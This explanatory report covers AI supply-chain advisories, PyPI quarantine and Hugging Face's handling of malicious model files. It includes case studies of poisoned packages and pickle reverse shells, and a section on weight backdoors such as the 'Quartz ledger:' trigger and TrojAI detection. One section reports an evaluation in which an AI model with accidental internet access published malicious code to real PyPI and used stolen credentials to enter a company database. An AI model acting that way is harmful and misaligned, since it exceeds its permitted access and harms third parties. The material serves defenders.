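# Quarantine and restoration of AI components after a supply-chain advisory, and the risk of false quarantine

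## What is an AI supply-chain advisory, and what does quarantine mean?

Companies and researchers build AI systems largely from components that other people publish, such as software packages, model files and datasets. Packages come mostly from public download services called registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models and datasets come mostly from model hubs such as Hugging Face. The publishers and services behind a system make up its supply chain. Attackers target it because one poisoned component can reach thousands of systems.

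When someone discovers that a component is dangerous, a security team can publish an advisory, which lists the vulnerable or malicious versions and explains what to do about them. The registry, the hub or the component's users can also quarantine it, which means blocking it temporarily during an investigation. Restoration returns the component and the systems that relied on it to normal use. A false quarantine is one that mistakenly blocks a safe component.

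Suppose a company that sells garden furniture runs a chatbot on its website. A software package sends customers' questions to a language model over the internet. Customers can also upload a photo of a broken chair, and a small image model identifies the part they need. The developers downloaded that model as a file from a hub and trained it further on a public dataset of furniture photographs.

A package is a program, so a malicious one can read whatever the company's software can read on the same machine, including passwords. A model file is mostly numbers, but if it uses pickle, a Python format common for models, it can run code when a program loads it. A dataset normally runs no code, but a model trained on a malicious one can learn harmful behavior.

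The company may not know about all of its components. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* names CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, among several frameworks that depend on LiteLLM, a package that gives programs one common way to call many different AI models. Developers who install CrewAI therefore also get LiteLLM, even if they never asked for it. A component can also arrive by accident. The makers of a Python package called OpenIRF meant to require `tqdm`, a popular progress-bar library, but typed `tdqm` in one file. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4761* (2026), `tdqm` is a known look-alike package under someone else's control.

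### Reading an advisory

Registries have often removed malicious packages without telling anyone. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) described how researchers used scattered public sources and paid feeds to work out which packages had been malicious. In response, they introduced a public database of malicious packages, hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. OSV, a public site that gathers advisories from many databases, republishes the database's reports in a common format that software can read. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) defines each field.

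LiteLLM has a record there because attackers published malicious releases of it on PyPI in March and October 2026. The record is OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), and its prefix identifies its home database. MAL is used for malicious packages, while ordinary vulnerabilities usually have a CVE number, as OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains. Other databases recorded the March attack under their own numbers, including OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), from PyPI's advisory database, and OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), from GitHub's. An alias field links equivalent records, and the raw data at GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) lists PyPI's record as the alias. By Chang and Cox's definition, two records are aliases only if they affect the same software in the same way. These two no longer meet that definition, because the MAL record now covers the October release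 and PyPI's covers only March. A tool that treats them as interchangeable can therefore get the October release wrong.

The ecosystem and the name come next, here PyPI and `litellm`. Both are necessary because npm and PyPI have unrelated packages that are both called `zlib`. Version 1.7.5 of the format, from January 2026, has a long list of permitted ecosystems, including Linux distributions and extensions for a code editor, but no model hub or dataset hub. OpenSSF accepts reports only on packages from ecosystems in that list. The furniture company can therefore look up LiteLLM in this database, but not its image model or its photographs.

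The affected versions are 1.82.7, 1.82.8 and 1.107.0. A record can list versions one by one, as this one does, or give a range. Software counts a version as affected if it is on the list, or if it falls at or after the version that introduced the problem and before the one that fixed it. Where no fix exists, the record can instead name a last affected version, and every later version is assumed safe. A range can also have no end. OSV's *MAL-2026-542* (2026), the record for an npm package, starts its range at 0 and never closes it, so every version matches, including any published later.

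The LiteLLM record also combines findings from three organizations, and it contradicts itself about the October version, 1.107.0. Google's open-source security team reported both March versions, and an OpenSSF scanning project reported one of them. The only listed source for the October version is Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, whose entry describes the release as harmless, with no sign of password-stealing code. The summary at the top of the same record says that every ready-to-install build contains three extra files, including a password stealer. The summary is correct, so anyone who read only Amazon's entry would have left the malware in place. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) quotes LiteLLM's confirmation that the release contained malware and reports a separate analysis by the security firm Socket that found malicious startup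 files.

OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) has a publication date of 24 March at 11:15 UTC, but that is the time of the OpenSSF scanner's report. The earliest import in the record's log is at 22:11 that evening. PyPI's own advisory is dated 16:15, so it probably reached the public first, despite its later publication time. The OSV record's publication date also stayed the same when more versions were added. The March revision listed two versions. The October release has its first logged import on 29 October, eight days after the attack, and only the modification date at the top of the page reflects this. A company that checks only for newly published records would miss the addition.

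The last field to look for is the withdrawal date, which the LiteLLM record lacks. A withdrawal date means that the publisher has retracted the advisory, and if there is none the advisory still stands. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026), on version 0.136.3 of FastAPI, a widely used Python package for building web services, was published on 23 May and withdrawn on 26 May. It was one of 157 false reports that OSV retracted that day, according to Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*. The summary is supposed to give the reason for a withdrawal, but FastAPI's still reads "Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)". The sample procedure in Chang and Cox for deciding whether a version is affected compares names and versions but does not check the withdrawal date, so a tool that copied it without adding that check would go on flagging FastAPI.

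In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk". The designation legally excludes a supplier from defense work and is not a security advisory about a component. A federal appeals court upheld it on 25 September (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

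### A flaw to patch or code to remove

According to GitHub, most vulnerabilities in open-source software are mistakes. A recent one affected PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face package for running image models like the one the furniture company uses to recognize chair parts. The package did not properly check the files it opened, so an attacker who got someone to open a malicious model file could run code on that person's computer. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) recommends upgrading to version 1.0.26. The company would upgrade the package and keep using it. Until then, it is at risk only if someone opens a malicious file, so it probably has time to test the upgrade first.

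The October release of LiteLLM contained malicious code that Python runs every time it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM. Removing the package is not enough, because the attacker may already have the passwords and access keys on the machine. PyPI's record of the March attack recommends replacing every credential the software could reach, isolating the machine and examining it. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* warns that running pip, the standard Python installer, to clean an infected machine can set off the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program.

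Malice therefore calls for much faster action than a flaw does, and for a different kind of proof. A researcher who reports a flaw has to show that the code can misbehave, not what its author intended. A record headed "malicious code" is an accusation, and it can put a whole project out of use. For LiteLLM the evidence was excellent: files that were absent from the project's public source code, their fingerprints, and the address to which they sent the stolen data. For FastAPI the evidence was that the new release listed an extra package as a dependency, called `fastar`, which the documentation did not mention and whose name looked suspicious. Amazon's report made this case "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains".

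The OpenIRF typo fits neither category. Amazon accepted in its report that the typo was a packaging error, but argued that the harm to anyone installing the package would be the same. That is a fair reason to warn people, but not to call OpenIRF malicious, and OSV withdrew that record too.

### Quarantine and its near relatives

An advisory doesn't block a component by itself; someone has to act on it. With malware, that action often comes before the advisory. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March after about 40 minutes, some five hours before PyPI published its own advisory. When GitHub began publishing malware advisories, it wrote each one after the package had been removed.

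Several other measures look like quarantine and work differently.

| Measure | Who imposes it | Does a new install succeed? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Registry, hub or installer | Yes, with a notice | Yes |
| Yanking | The project's maintainer | Usually only for someone who asks for that exact version | Yes |
| Cooldown | The downstream user, or a service they install through | Not until the release is old enough; older releases install normally | It lapses by itself |
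| Quarantine | Registry or hub; a company can also do it on its own systems | No | Yes |
| Deletion | Maintainer or registry | No | On PyPI, practically never |

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* defines a quarantined project as one "considered generally unsafe for use, e.g. due to malware". The registry must refuse new uploads to the project and must not offer any of its files for download. A project can also be marked "archived", meaning it will get no more updates, or "deprecated", meaning something newer has replaced it. In both cases the files stay available, and installers will at most show a warning.

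Yanking is the measure people most easily mistake for quarantine. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends it for releases that are broken or contain a vulnerability, and describes it as a gentler alternative to deletion. Installers skip a yanked release if another version meets the request. But if the furniture company's setup file has the line `litellm==1.82.8`, which asks for exactly that version, the rules in Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* let an installer fetch it even after it is yanked, with a warning. This is sensible for a release with a bug, since it keeps old systems running, but it would be disastrous for one that steals passwords.

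Deleting a project stops people from installing it, but deletion is "pretty much irrevocable" (PyPI, 2024). PyPI added quarantine partly because its small security staff needed a way to act quickly without destroying a project that might turn out to be harmless.

A cooldown holds back every new release for a set number of days, whether or not anyone suspects it, in the hope that someone else will find any malware first. The Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security runs an installation service with a three-day wait for PyPI packages and, according to ITmedia, says that the October attack harmed none of its users. The firm's term for the wait translates as "quarantine period", but in this report a quarantine always means a block on a particular component that somebody suspects.

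### The four outcomes

A component is either harmful or safe, and at any moment it is either in quarantine or available.

| | In quarantine | Available |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Correct quarantine: new installs stop | Missed threat: people go on installing it |
| **Safe** | False quarantine: people lose something they need | Normal service |

One release can move between these boxes, and it can be in different boxes for the registry and its users at the same time. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a missed threat on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes on 21 October, until it was removed. FastAPI 0.136.3 stayed in normal service on PyPI throughout the three days it was flagged, but any company whose tools blocked it because of the advisory had a false quarantine.

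The table also depends on what counts as one component. Python's quarantine rule applies to a whole project, so it makes every version unavailable. If LiteLLM has two poisoned releases and the furniture company is running a clean one from months earlier, a project-wide quarantine is correct for the poisoned releases but false for the company's. The next time the company rebuilds its chatbot from scratch, the build fails.

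## How do package registries quarantine a suspect release?

Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly responded to malicious projects by deleting them. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine*, they often banned the name too, so nobody could register it again. This works well for most of the malware they see, because a typical malicious project is new, with one release and one or two files, and no honest user depends on it.

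Deletion is a poor tool when an administrator isn't sure a project is malicious, because it is so hard to undo. Staff can rebuild some of the database entries, but PyPI describes the job as time-consuming and tricky and reserves it for catastrophes. An administrator with doubts therefore had to either risk destroying a harmless project or let people keep installing the files during the investigation.

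### From report to verdict

The process starts with a report, which people sent by email until PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to project pages (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Only logged-in users see the button, which helps PyPI track reports and prevent abuse. PyPI also lets a group of security researchers, called Observers, send reports straight from their own software. Between March and August 2024, PyPI received 498 reports through the button and 403 from Observers (PyPI, *Safety & Security Engineer*, 2024). It relies heavily on a few reporters, as three of the 76 people or firms reporting had sent more than 200 reports each.

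An administrator then reads the report and decides whether it is right. In the year to August 2024, PyPI resolved over 90% of these cases within a day, and more than 95% of those took under a minute of an administrator's time.

PyPI administrators can now quarantine a project in harder cases. Quarantine removes the project from the index that installers such as pip use to find files, so new installations can't find it. The project's files and history stay in PyPI's database. PyPI designed the controls to work from a phone because administrators often handle reports at night or on holiday.

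A project can leave quarantine in two ways. If the administrator clears it, PyPI returns it to the index with its releases intact, and can quarantine it again if new evidence appears. If the administrator confirms the report, they delete the project. The owner can't lift the quarantine, but can sometimes remove the reason for it. One project that PyPI cleared early on had contained obfuscated code, which PyPI's rules forbid. The owner corrected the problem after PyPI contacted them.

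### What owners and users can still see and do

During a quarantine, the owner and security researchers can see the project's status, but the owner can't change the project. An attacker who has taken over the owner's account therefore can't upload a second malicious release, but an honest owner also can't replace the bad release with a clean one. PyPI considered giving trusted researchers a tool to download the blocked files for study, but shelved the idea because it hadn't yet settled how to control access to the tool.

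The block affects only new downloads. A copy already on a company's machines keeps running, along with any malware in it, so the company needs to find out about the quarantine. For a long time, the company's software had no good way to detect it, because PyPI showed the status on its web pages but not in the interface that installers use.

When a program requests a project's list of files, PyPI now also returns the project's status, which can be "active", "archived" or "quarantined". An installer can use the status to explain why an installation failed. A mirror, which is a copy of the registry run by another organization, can use it to stop serving files that it copied before the quarantine. Both uses depend on software that checks the status, and the Python Packaging User Guide allows installers to show a warning but doesn't require them to.

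The format also has an optional field for the reason, which PyPI left empty when it introduced the feature. If the furniture company's build fails because PyPI has quarantined LiteLLM, its developers can see the quarantine in the status, but not which version is bad or whether they are running it. They need an advisory to find that out, and it can come hours after the quarantine.

The status is available in both the interface's HTML and JSON formats. PyPI (2026) has since frozen the HTML format, so any new features will go into JSON. JSON is therefore the better choice for tools that watch for quarantines.

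### Automatic quarantine

People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, counted one full-time safety employee, helped by a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. With so few staff, a report that arrives on a Saturday night can wait a long time before anyone reads it.

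In 2024 PyPI proposed automatically quarantining a project after credible reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user. The rule would count only one report from all ordinary users combined, so they could never trigger a quarantine by themselves. Anyone can open a PyPI account, so without this limit a prankster or a rival with a few accounts could get a healthy project quarantined.

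The limit can delay quarantine when many ordinary users correctly report a malicious release. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM in March 2026. Under the 2024 proposal, if none of the reporters was an Observer, those reports would have counted as one, and LiteLLM would have stayed up until an administrator acted.

PyPI now runs an automatic rule of this general kind. It has said that reports from trusted reporters add weight and can trigger a quarantine, and it has promised a fuller explanation in a later post. Its incident report doesn't give the threshold, so the rule may or may not use the combinations in the 2024 proposal. Hopper still described automatic quarantine as unfinished in May 2026, but PyPI says the system had already acted on a real attack in March.

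That attack was on `telnyx`, the Python package of a company that sells telecom services to software developers. Attackers published two malicious releases, 4.87.1 and 4.87.2. They hid their code inside audio files, which don't look out of place in a telecom company's package, as the SANS Internet Storm Center described. On Windows, the malware also put a program in the Startup folder.

PyPI received the first report about telnyx 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload and quarantined it automatically 1 hour 57 minutes later, so people could install the malware for 3 hours 42 minutes. LiteLLM, which drew 13 reports, was quarantined faster, 1 hour 12 minutes after its first report. An automatic rule has to wait for reports to accumulate, which probably takes longer for a package with fewer users. But it works even when no administrator is awake, and without it telnyx might have stayed up for much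 longer.

### One release or the whole project

When PyPI designed quarantine, it considered blocking single releases instead of whole projects. It could have built this on yanking, which already works on individual releases, and people using older versions of an established project would have been unaffected. PyPI decided the extra complexity wasn't worth it, because nearly all malware came in new projects that were malicious throughout, and bad releases in mature projects were rare. It accepted that such cases would happen and said it would watch for them.

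PyPI quarantined projects repeatedly in 2026, including LiteLLM, telnyx and PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training AI models. PyTorch Lightning had two malicious releases on 30 April. According to AgentGuard's *PyTorch Lightning malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3* (2026), PyPI's administrators quarantined the whole project and later removed only the two bad versions. The original design handles mature projects this way.

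The case of Microsoft's `agent-framework`, a toolkit for building AI agents, is less clear. On 17 November 2026 someone used the project's real account to publish version 1.26.1, which contained a password stealer. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published a second malicious version, 1.26.2, which PyPI removed about eight minutes after that. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* likewise puts the two releases 33 minutes apart.

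The second upload shows that PyPI did not keep the whole project in quarantine, because a quarantined project accepts no new files. It does not show what PyPI did block.

Published accounts disagree about what happened to two compromised releases of Microsoft's Python agent framework on PyPI. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, the security firm StepSecurity says that PyPI quarantined both releases and that the second was uploaded after the first had been blocked. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* says that PyPI quarantined the publisher, which would mean blocking an account. According to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026), the security firm OX Security reported that a safe version had replaced 1.26.1 before 1.26.2 appeared.

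PyPI probably either took down only the bad release and left the project open, or quarantined the project, removed the release and reopened the project within a couple of minutes. The second explanation would fit OX's account. In either case, the project was accepting uploads while the attacker could still publish.

PyPI can remove one release and leave the rest, as it did with PyTorch Lightning. There is much less evidence that it can quarantine one release, meaning block it completely but reversibly. Its published design has no such state, and the status that installers read applies to the whole project. I read "quarantined" in the press accounts of agent-framework as loose wording for "taken down". In *Pre-Pep*, a discussion among Python developers about holding releases back before publication, one participant said automatic quarantine of individual files would be useful, which suggests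 that it didn't exist at the time.

With a release-level block, people could have gone on installing version 1.26.0 of agent-framework, which was clean. But such a block works only if PyPI can keep attackers from publishing. Attackers who have stolen publishing rights can upload a new version as soon as one is blocked, or several at once. In May 2026 a compromised account published three malicious releases of `durabletask`, another Microsoft package, within 35 minutes, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026). The safest order would be to freeze the whole project, cancel the stolen credentials, remove the bad releases and then reopen the project. A release-level block makes sense once the attacker is locked out, or when a release is merely suspicious and no credentials have been stolen.

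It also assumes that the older versions are clean. A release can contain several files, for example one for each type of computer, and PyPI used to let owners add files long after publishing a release. An attacker with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method, but it returned to the idea of a restriction after the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. It warned users not to rely on the new behavior yet, because their software cannot check whether a given release is closed.

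### Placeholders and private package stores

npm deals with a wholly malicious package by removing its versions and publishing a placeholder under the same name. The placeholder is a single version numbered `0.0.1-security`, containing a short notice and no working code. Because npm's security team controls it, the attacker can't take the name back. When an established package has one bad release, npm usually removes just that release.

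PyPI returns an error when someone requests a quarantined project. If someone requests the latest version of a package that npm has replaced with a placeholder, the installation appears to work, but the program breaks when it tries to use the missing code. Requesting a specific earlier version from npm returns an error. npm can undo a replacement, as it did in 2025 after mistakenly replacing `stylus`, a popular styling tool. But a placeholder makes the decision look final, so it is a bad choice for a package that is only under suspicion.

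A company can also run its own quarantine if its developers download packages through a private store instead of directly from PyPI or npm. This store, often called a package proxy, fetches packages from the registry and passes them on. Cloudsmith's *Package Quarantine* explains how customers of its commercial service can block downloads of a package in their store and restore access later, by hand or through their own software.

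According to Cloudsmith's *Supply chain security*, the service rechecks packages against its policies on a schedule and after certain events, so it will block a package again if someone releases it by hand and it still matches the policy. Suppose the furniture company automatically blocks anything named in a malware advisory, and the advisory turns out to be wrong. Clicking "Unquarantine" releases the package only until the next check. To keep it available, the company has to change the policy or add an exception, unless the publisher withdraws the advisory and the policy takes account of that.

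A private store gives the company more control than PyPI does over which versions to block. It can block LiteLLM 1.82.8 and keep supplying an older version that the company's developers have checked, even while PyPI has hidden the whole project. But a store that copied 1.82.8 before the quarantine may keep supplying it afterwards, so the company needs to track the registry's decisions as well as its own.

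### How quickly PyPI responds

In its latest annual figures, PyPI (2025) reported handling more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. In 2023, most responses came within about eight hours, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023).

PyPI describes this as significant progress, and it probably is for the typical report. The improvement is harder to see for the slowest reports. PyPI was already resolving over 90% of cases within a day in the year to August 2024, and the slowest case in its 2024 data, which took about four days, fell over the July 4th holiday weekend. The figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the 2024 figure counts all incoming issues and the 2025 figure counts only malware reports.

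All of them measure the time from the report to the response, leaving out the time before anyone notices the malware, which can be just as long. The recent attacks on established packages show more of the timeline.

| Release | Upload to first report | First report to block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
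| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | – | – | 31 min |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November 2026 | – | – | about 8 min |

The LiteLLM figures come from PyPI, whose account is more detailed than the LiteLLM notice that put the time at about 40 minutes. The table covers only four releases from three attacks, too few to show a trend. The second agent-framework release was also unusual, because PyPI and several security firms were already looking at the project when it appeared.

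A delay does more harm when the package is popular. TechRadar put agent-framework's normal rate at around 287 downloads an hour and estimated about 150 downloads of the malicious versions. At the normal rate, there would have been about 1,150 downloads in four hours. These figures are at best a rough guide to the number of victims, because the count covers the whole project and some downloads come from mirrors and security scanners.

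### Examining a suspect file safely

Scanners can also be compromised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of one of its AI models, Claude Mythos 5, with an exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but a setup error gave it access.

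In the exercise, the model found instructions telling the made-up company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to create the package with malicious code inside so that the company's computers would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and after several failures it found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It published the package on the real PyPI, and PyPI's automated security systems removed it about an hour later. PyPI has since tightened its checks on disposable email addresses.

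In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded the package and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code copied the company's credentials and sent them to the model, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. Anthropic first attributed the incident mainly to an operational failure and said the model had believed it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the model had also been reckless and disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

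Quarantine could not have protected the scanner, because the scanner downloaded the package before PyPI removed it. Scanners are supposed to check new releases early, and cooldowns depend on their doing so. The mistake was in how the scanner opened the package. Python packages can run code during installation, so a scanner that installs a package runs any code its author put there. Anthropic believes that this company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, and the machine it ran on held real credentials.

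Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, describes how StepSecurity does the same work. It opens each package in a fresh, isolated environment, which it destroys afterwards. The environment contains no passwords or customer data, and a monitor records every program that starts, every file that changes and every attempt to contact another computer. Malware that looks for something to steal finds nothing, and the attempt is evidence against the package. StepSecurity sells security tools, including this monitor, so the description is partly an advertisement. But the precautions are ordinary, and using a disposable, isolated environment with no secrets in it would have prevented the theft of the scanner's credentials or made it worthless.

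Removing stored passwords from the environment may not be enough. The malware in agent-framework also tried to request new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud service using the machine's own permissions. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". A scanner on a rented cloud machine can have this ability even if it stores no passwords, so its operator also has to remove the machine's permission to request tokens before opening any suspect package.

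## What happens to a model that is flagged as unsafe?

Hugging Face, the most widely used model hub, usually puts a warning next to a suspect file and leaves it in place, whereas PyPI hides a suspect package while someone investigates it. Hugging Face staff can also block a model completely, but in the best-documented cases they did so only after outside researchers wrote to them.

### How a model file can run code

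A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A program has to rebuild the model from the file before anyone can use it, and some formats let the file's author add instructions for that step.

A model saved as a pickle file can run an attacker's code when someone loads it, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one by one. Some import a function that is already on the computer, and others run that function on data from the file. Pickle needs these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to call `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as a program, on malicious code stored in the file. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the planted code runs and the data then loads as usual, so an attack with no visible output would leave the victim with a working file and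 no sign of trouble.

Other models come with separate Python scripts. The inventor of a new model design has to publish the code that applies the weights, because standard software doesn't support the design yet. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) covers around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. (A repository is a hub's folder for one model or dataset, including its history.) Hugging Face's main library runs the scripts only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. The scripts can then do anything the user's own programs can.

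A model can carry code in one of its layers, which are the steps of its calculation. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives the example of the Lambda layer in Keras, a Python library for building models.

Weight-only formats can't contain such instructions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) names two of them: safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, and GGUF, which many people use to run language models on their own computers. If the furniture company loads its image model from a safetensors file, the file can't make Python run anything. That protects the company only if it loads nothing else from the repository, because attackers can put a malicious script next to a harmless weights file and write instructions telling people to run the script.

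### What the label means

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository each time someone saves a new version. ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, catches known malware but not pickle attacks. For those, Hugging Face lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. It also shows scan results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog's scanner also analyzes what the code does, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious.

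Hugging Face gives each scanned file an "ok" or an "infected" badge. A file with no badge may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge isn't evidence that the file is clean. If any file looks unsafe, everyone who visits the repository sees a warning. Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* has a line near the top that reads "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe", and it shows the suspicious import beside the file's name. The flagged file was still there more than two years after staff added it.

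The label doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file. In the Hugging Face forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether an unsafe label on a recommendation model would get the account closed, and was told that the label was just a warning to users and the repository's owner. The security firm Trail of Bits concluded in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files. The label is also easy to miss because it appears on a web page that the company's software doesn't open when it downloads the model by name.

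Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. This advice is reasonable for an honest owner, who can upload the same weights in safetensors format, but much less useful when the owner is the attacker, who can delete the file, clear the warning and upload another version. People who downloaded the first version would see no warning if they came back to check. The deleted file also stays in the repository's history unless the owner erases it there too, so software that requests the earlier commit will still get it.

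### When staff block a model

Under the policy text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, malicious code is "subject to immediate action", and Hugging Face staff can remove or disable content and suspend accounts. An owner who disagrees can complain to the company's legal address.

Any user can report a repository from its page, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, which the attacker can also see. The researchers in all three cases below contacted Hugging Face's security team instead.

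A disabled repository on Hugging Face still has a page. The page for *image2text*, for example, shows the message "Access to this model has been disabled" and gives the reason, which is an empty model rather than malware. Software can also check whether a repository is disabled, because Hugging Face's Python library includes a "disabled" field in each repository's record (*Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*).

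| | Unsafe label | Disabled repository | PyPI quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Scanners, automatically | Hugging Face staff | An administrator or an automatic rule |
| Can people still download? | Yes | No | No |
| What it covers | One file, with a warning on the repository | The whole repository | The whole project |
| What the owner can do | Delete the file | Complain to Hugging Face | Nothing until PyPI decides, though PyPI may ask for a correction |

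Hugging Face's closest equivalent to quarantine is disabling a repository. PyPI can block a project while it is still only under suspicion, but Hugging Face usually responds to suspicion with a label and seems to block access after staff have confirmed the problem. A mistaken label does little damage, which matters because owners do report them, as in *Unsafe classification and false-positive*. However, people may download a harmful file before anyone confirms that it is harmful.

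### Three removals

On 20 January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. Loading either one opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. Neither model had an unsafe label, because the attacker had packaged the files in a way that Hugging Face's scanner couldn't handle. Hugging Face removed both less than 24 hours after the report and then improved the scanner. People could have downloaded the models for much longer than that, but few probably did. The models didn't imitate any popular model, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* quotes Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, who thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a real attack.

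A similar attack in March 2026 was better disguised. On 27 March, someone uploaded a repository presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known Chinese language model. It contained no real weights, only a pickle file that opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) records that it had 108 downloads by 30 March, when researchers found and reported it. Hugging Face's scanners showed either "No issue" or "Queued". The file was about 10 kilobytes, while a real model of that design would need about 300 megabytes, so even a simple file-size check would have flagged it.

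The researchers found it with ModelShield, the system in Ali and Case, which loads each model on an isolated machine and monitors what it does. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days of hearing about it. ModelShield later found other malware, including a fake version of MiniLM, a small language model, that had 126 downloads an hour after its upload. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, as some are on PyPI, since it is unlikely that 126 people chose an unknown model in its first hour. The same is likely true of the 108 downloads.

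Download counts can also be faked. On 7 May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a copy of a real OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had usernames in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

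The attackers copied OpenAI's description nearly word for word and added an instruction to run a script, so the attack did not depend on a malicious weights file. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser logins and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the script first fetched its commands from a public website, the attackers could change the malware without touching the repository, and rescanning it would have found nothing different.

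Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by one other account on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Five of them had GGUF in their names, so people who had learned to prefer weight-only formats might have trusted them. Removing only the reported repository can leave most of an attack in place, so staff also need to search the rest of the hub for the same script and web addresses.

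### A backdoor in the weights

The scanners described so far all look for code or for what code does, but a model can be harmful even when its file contains only numbers. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that correctly answers that the capital of Peru is Lima, even when the user suggests Quito. If the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

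A safetensors file can contain a backdoored model and still pass every malware scan. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor either, unless a tester happens to type the trigger.

From 2019 to the mid-2020s, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program called TrojAI to find ways to detect backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models that have clean versions for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's tests.

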